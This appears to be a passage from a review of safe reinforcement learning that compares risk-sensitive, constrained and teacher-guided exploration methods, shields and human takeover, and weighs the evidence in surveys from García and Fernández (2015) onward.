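| Optimisation criterion | Risk-sensitive | Exponential utility, mean minus variance, rescaled TD errors, probability of an error state, fixed safety penalties, intrinsic fear |
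| Optimisation criterion | Constrained | Moldovan and Abbeel's way back, self-adjusting penalty weights, ActSafe |
| Optimisation criterion | Other | Value at risk, CVaR from a learned distribution of returns |
| Exploration process | Outside knowledge | Initial values, demonstrations, Mentee, expert takeover |
| Exploration process | Risk-directed | Law's safety score, Gehring and Precup's controllability |

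The groups overlap. A fixed safety penalty belongs with the risk-sensitive criteria because the agent maximises a weighted sum of return and risk. If the algorithm instead adjusts the weight to meet a limit, the same penalty is part of a constrained method.

The table does not include curiosity bonuses. García and Fernández discuss exploration bonuses as a way of choosing actions, alongside epsilon-greedy and softmax, but not as a way of making exploration safe.

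### The verdicts of 2015

Their main criticism of worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria is that these can make an agent too cautious. Besides Gaskett's cliff world, they cite an investment experiment by Castro and colleagues (2012), in which an agent could buy an asset that sometimes defaulted. The agent maximised the Sharpe ratio, a common financial measure that divides the average return by the standard deviation of returns, and almost never bought the asset. Castro and colleagues suggested that other risk measures might be more prudent.

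García and Fernández objected that these criteria distort the agent's values. Distributional methods have since weakened this objection, because an agent can calculate both the mean and CVaR from the same quantiles. But both are still calculated for the cautious policy the agent is following, so they can't be used to tell how much return a less cautious policy would get.

The survey also concludes that most researchers who change the criterion want a safe policy at the end of training and are less interested in accidents during training. This conclusion has held up better, and the more recent work by Luo and Delage and by Moghimi and Ku has the same focus. The survey adds that a risk function, whether it shapes the objective or only the exploration, helps only once the agent has learned it.

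García and Fernández conclude that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid every undesirable situation without outside knowledge. They based this on argument rather than experiment, but the theorems by Cohen and colleagues and by Plaut and colleagues have since supported it formally.

Knowledge supplied only at the start of training may not be enough to keep exploration safe. The winners of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition began with several neural networks that copied error-free teachers, then allowed only slight changes to them. This probably reduced crashes, but the competition scored performance after learning, so the evidence is indirect. An agent that keeps exploring will also reach states that no demonstration covered. An agent that borrows knowledge from another task must first have learned that task safely.

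### When an agent should ask for help

For these reasons, García and Fernández favour a teacher who stays available throughout training. Deciding when the teacher should act is difficult. A human teacher who steps in by intuition may react differently to two nearly identical situations, and constant supervision is expensive.

Clouse (1997) had the agent ask for help when all its actions had similar estimated values, which he took as a sign of uncertainty. This works badly in a maze where each step loses 1 point and the agent can reverse a wrong turn, because a wrong turn then lowers its score by only 2 points. Even a fully trained agent would have similar estimated values for its actions everywhere in the maze and would keep asking for help.

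In their own earlier work, García and Fernández used unfamiliarity instead. Their agent stored the situations it had handled safely and asked a teacher for help when its current state was too far from all of them. With a threshold of 1 metre, a robot would act alone until it was 1 metre from the nearest familiar position, which is too late if a stairwell begins at 95 cm. A later version therefore made the agent gradually more likely to follow the teacher as the distance grew.

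A teacher who reacts to the current state may step in too late to prevent an accident. A learned risk function can warn the agent earlier, but only after enough experience. García and Fernández recommended combining the two, so that the agent asks for help both in unfamiliar states and in familiar ones with a high estimated risk. They called this an open problem. Hu and colleagues' self-driving agent comes close to this combination, since it hands over control based on predicted danger and does so more readily after a surprise.

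### Why constraints became popular

Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 into the groups of the 2015 survey. Constrained methods had become the largest group, with 18 papers, and no paper used a worst-case criterion. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also describe constraints as the more common choice in recent safety work, and Kushwaha and colleagues call them the prevalent formalism.

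One reason for the change is that the alternatives are too cautious. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues understand why researchers avoid worst-case criteria in common applications, since these criteria can be so restrictive, but suggest reconsidering them where human lives are at stake. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez present CVaR as a softer version of the worst case, so a risk measure still has a role when the designer wants reliable performance in an uncertain environment.

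Constraints also suit tasks whose limits come from outside the learning problem. García and Fernández describe a tax-collection system that Abe and colleagues deployed at the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance. The system had to stay within legal, business and resource limits, which are easier to state as constraints than as a degree of risk aversion.

The mathematics is convenient too. Kushwaha and colleagues explain how to turn a small constrained problem with known probabilities into a *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

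return = Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

cost = Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a)

Both totals are simple weighted sums of the same unknowns. In the staircase example with a limit of one fall per hundred crossings, suppose the robot takes the short route on a fraction x of its trips. It falls on 5% of those trips, so its average return and cost are

return = 10.25x + 5(1 − x)

cost = 0.05x ≤ 0.01

The best choice is x = 0.2, with an average return of 6.05. This is the same mixture that the self-adjusting penalty reached after many falls, but the robot could calculate it without falling if it knew the 5% risk. Variance doesn't have this simple form because it depends on the square of the average return.

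García and Fernández, by contrast, had warned in their 2015 survey that many constrained problems are computationally intractable. The two claims are compatible because they concern different constraints. With a limit on expected cost, the problem is a linear program when the environment is small and known, while enforcing Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return is NP-hard. García and Fernández also objected that designers may set the limit too high or too low, and that a limit on the return or its variance doesn't prevent an immediate disaster.

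In a later review, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez also note that self-adjusting penalties are sensitive to their starting values and learning rates. They describe an alternative, interior-point policy optimisation, which adds a term proportional to log(d − cost) to the objective. This term falls towards minus infinity as the expected cost approaches the limit d, which discourages the agent from reaching the limit. The designer still has to identify every relevant constraint, which the reviewers consider hard in some applications.

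Villalobos-Arias and colleagues similarly argue that costs and constraints can discourage an agent from collecting the same reward endlessly, as the circling bicycle did, but that the designer must then decide how much risk to accept for a given reward. They suggest looking to multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns with several goals and the designer chooses among the resulting behaviours.

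The shift is partly a change in how papers are labelled. García and Fernández classed Geibel and Wysotzki's method as optimising a weighted sum of return and risk, whereas Kushwaha and colleagues, summarising García and Fernández's survey, cite the method as an example of a constrained criterion. Both labels are defensible because the method adjusts the weight to meet a limit on risk. Counts of papers in each group therefore depend on how the reviewer classifies such methods.

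### Safeguards during operation

Limits on average cost are too weak when a single violation does permanent damage. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose motor torque must never exceed a maximum, because exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware. Drones may have to stay within an altitude range, and cars must keep a minimum distance from other vehicles. Such limits apply at every step, and engineers often enforce them with a shield outside the learned policy.

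Theorists can also represent a hard limit inside the learning problem by sending the agent to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty after any violation. If the agent learns by trial, the designer must again choose how large the penalty should be, and the penalty comes only after a violation, whereas a shield can block the first unsafe action.

Definitions of safety have changed along with the methods. García and Fernández defined safe reinforcement learning by reasonable performance and respect for constraints, during or after learning. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez adopt that definition and also require that the reward match the real purpose of the task and that people be able to intervene. A review by Gu and colleagues (2022), which they quote, also includes resistance to adversarial attacks.

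Their practical checklist puts a safety layer after the choice of reward, data and training method. They consider human intervention the best safeguard where it is feasible. It prevents every violation if the person always acts correctly and in time, but it requires so much supervision that it is hard to use in complex environments.

The next option is a shield, which works only if the system can detect the danger from the current state and action while a recovery action still exists. Some shields check only one step ahead, so they may act too late for a robot that needs several metres to stop. If nobody can write the rule in advance, a system can learn when to intervene, but Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez warn that a learned shield can't guarantee safety, especially during training.

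The checklist also includes using recordings, simulators and expert advice before the agent starts exploring, since safety is hardest to maintain early in training. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez repeat the 2015 conclusion that no method can prevent all harm without outside knowledge. One method they describe teaches the agent a second policy that returns it to its starting point, but that policy can fail until the agent has learned both how to return and when.

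In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) survey robots that combine learned models with sensors, controllers and computing hardware, and discuss safeguards as part of the whole machine. They define safety as keeping risks within stated limits during both learning and operation, and list constraints, monitoring, recovery and human takeover as ways to do this. They explain that robots need these safeguards because a failed attempt may damage something or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan.

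In one example from Gao and colleagues, a robot closes its gripper without securing a cup. Its estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. A risk-sensitive objective could teach the robot that such attempts are risky, but it wouldn't identify the faulty component. Gao and colleagues also point out that safety can conflict with autonomy. A robot that needs fewer interventions costs less to run, but withholding help it needs can be dangerous.

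### Curiosity in the surveys

The surveys provide little support for curiosity as a safety method. Ladosz and colleagues divide exploration research into work on exploring in as few steps as possible and work on exploring safely, and they place curiosity bonuses in the first group. They also compare the methods by complexity, computing effort and overall performance, none of which measures harm. The mixed verdict on curiosity in Hao and colleagues' 2021 survey, mentioned earlier, also concerns performance.

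García and Fernández are more critical of exploration driven by optimism. They consider R-max potentially unsafe because it sends the agent to unknown states, which other researchers have linked with danger. They accept its use within a set of policies already considered safe, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's method.

García and Fernández suggest using some of the same measurements as curiosity rewards to identify potentially catastrophic situations. One such measurement is the visit count, which earns a curious agent a bonus when it is low. Suppose a robot has crossed one square a hundred times and never entered the square beside it. A count bonus would send the robot to the new square, while their approach would have it ask for help first. A robot could do both by using the count to choose where to explore and asking a teacher to guide it there.

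In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández argue that efficient exploration means fewer dangerous trials, but they are discussing exploration guided by a teacher. A teacher's guidance towards promising areas reduces the number of samples an agent needs, which they consider important in risky tasks. A teacher can also steer the agent away from hazards, which a curiosity bonus alone can't do. García and Fernández, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, and Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez all report no evidence that curiosity by itself makes exploration safer.

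### How strong the evidence is

Only Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe a systematic search in detail. They searched six databases for papers that mentioned safe reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning together with risk sensitivity or risk management. They had 418 papers after removing duplicates, although their abstract refers to thousands. From these, they kept peer-reviewed papers that proposed or extended a method and tested it in at least one experiment.

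These search terms can miss papers on constraints or curiosity that don't use the word "safe". For example, the final list omits Tessler and colleagues' method for learning a penalty weight, though it includes Stooke and colleagues' work on penalties and Keramati and colleagues' work on optimism. Such omissions make the sample a poor guide to research on curiosity. They may also cause it to understate the popularity of constraints, so they don't undermine the finding that constrained methods were the largest group.

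The other surveys involve more personal judgement. García and Fernández do not explain how they searched for papers, and the measure of risk they recommend, familiarity with the current state, is the basis of their own algorithms. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez say their summary of the literature is not comprehensive. Gao and colleagues call theirs a narrative review and chose studies for their relevance to physical action. Kushwaha and colleagues decided in advance to focus on constraints, so the space they give constrained methods is not evidence that those methods work better.

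A method's popularity is weak evidence that it works, and comparing methods on the same tasks would be more informative. García and Fernández, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, and Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez reviewed other people's results without running such a comparison. García and Fernández explain that a common benchmark is difficult to design because researchers mean different things by risk. An agent that minimises variance and one that asks for help in unfamiliar states may both succeed under their designers' definitions of risk and still behave quite differently.

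Without common tests, a survey can repeat a theoretical guarantee that experiments have put in doubt. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez write that constrained policy optimization guarantees that each update satisfies the constraints, though approximation errors affect its overall performance. They don't mention Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym comparison, in which the algorithm failed to satisfy the constraints.

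The surveyed experiments are also narrow. Of the 72 papers that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues examined, 58 tested their methods in only one area, such as engineering or simple test problems. Grid worlds appeared in 26 papers. The reviewers identified 178 sources of risk and judged that 67 represented no real-world harm. In 148 cases, the main victim was the agent itself, so the literature offers much less evidence about agents that endanger people or damage their surroundings.

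Rare accidents are almost entirely missing. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues estimated how likely each bad outcome was once the agent took an action that could lead to it. They found none with a probability below 1%, although they couldn't estimate it for 35 of the 178. By this measure, getting trapped in a pit counts as certain if the pit traps every agent that steps into it, while a robot's slip that happens once in a thousand steps would fall below 1%. Learning from experience is slowest for accidents this rare, and they are the ones for which a designer would most want to know whether a risk-sensitive objective works.
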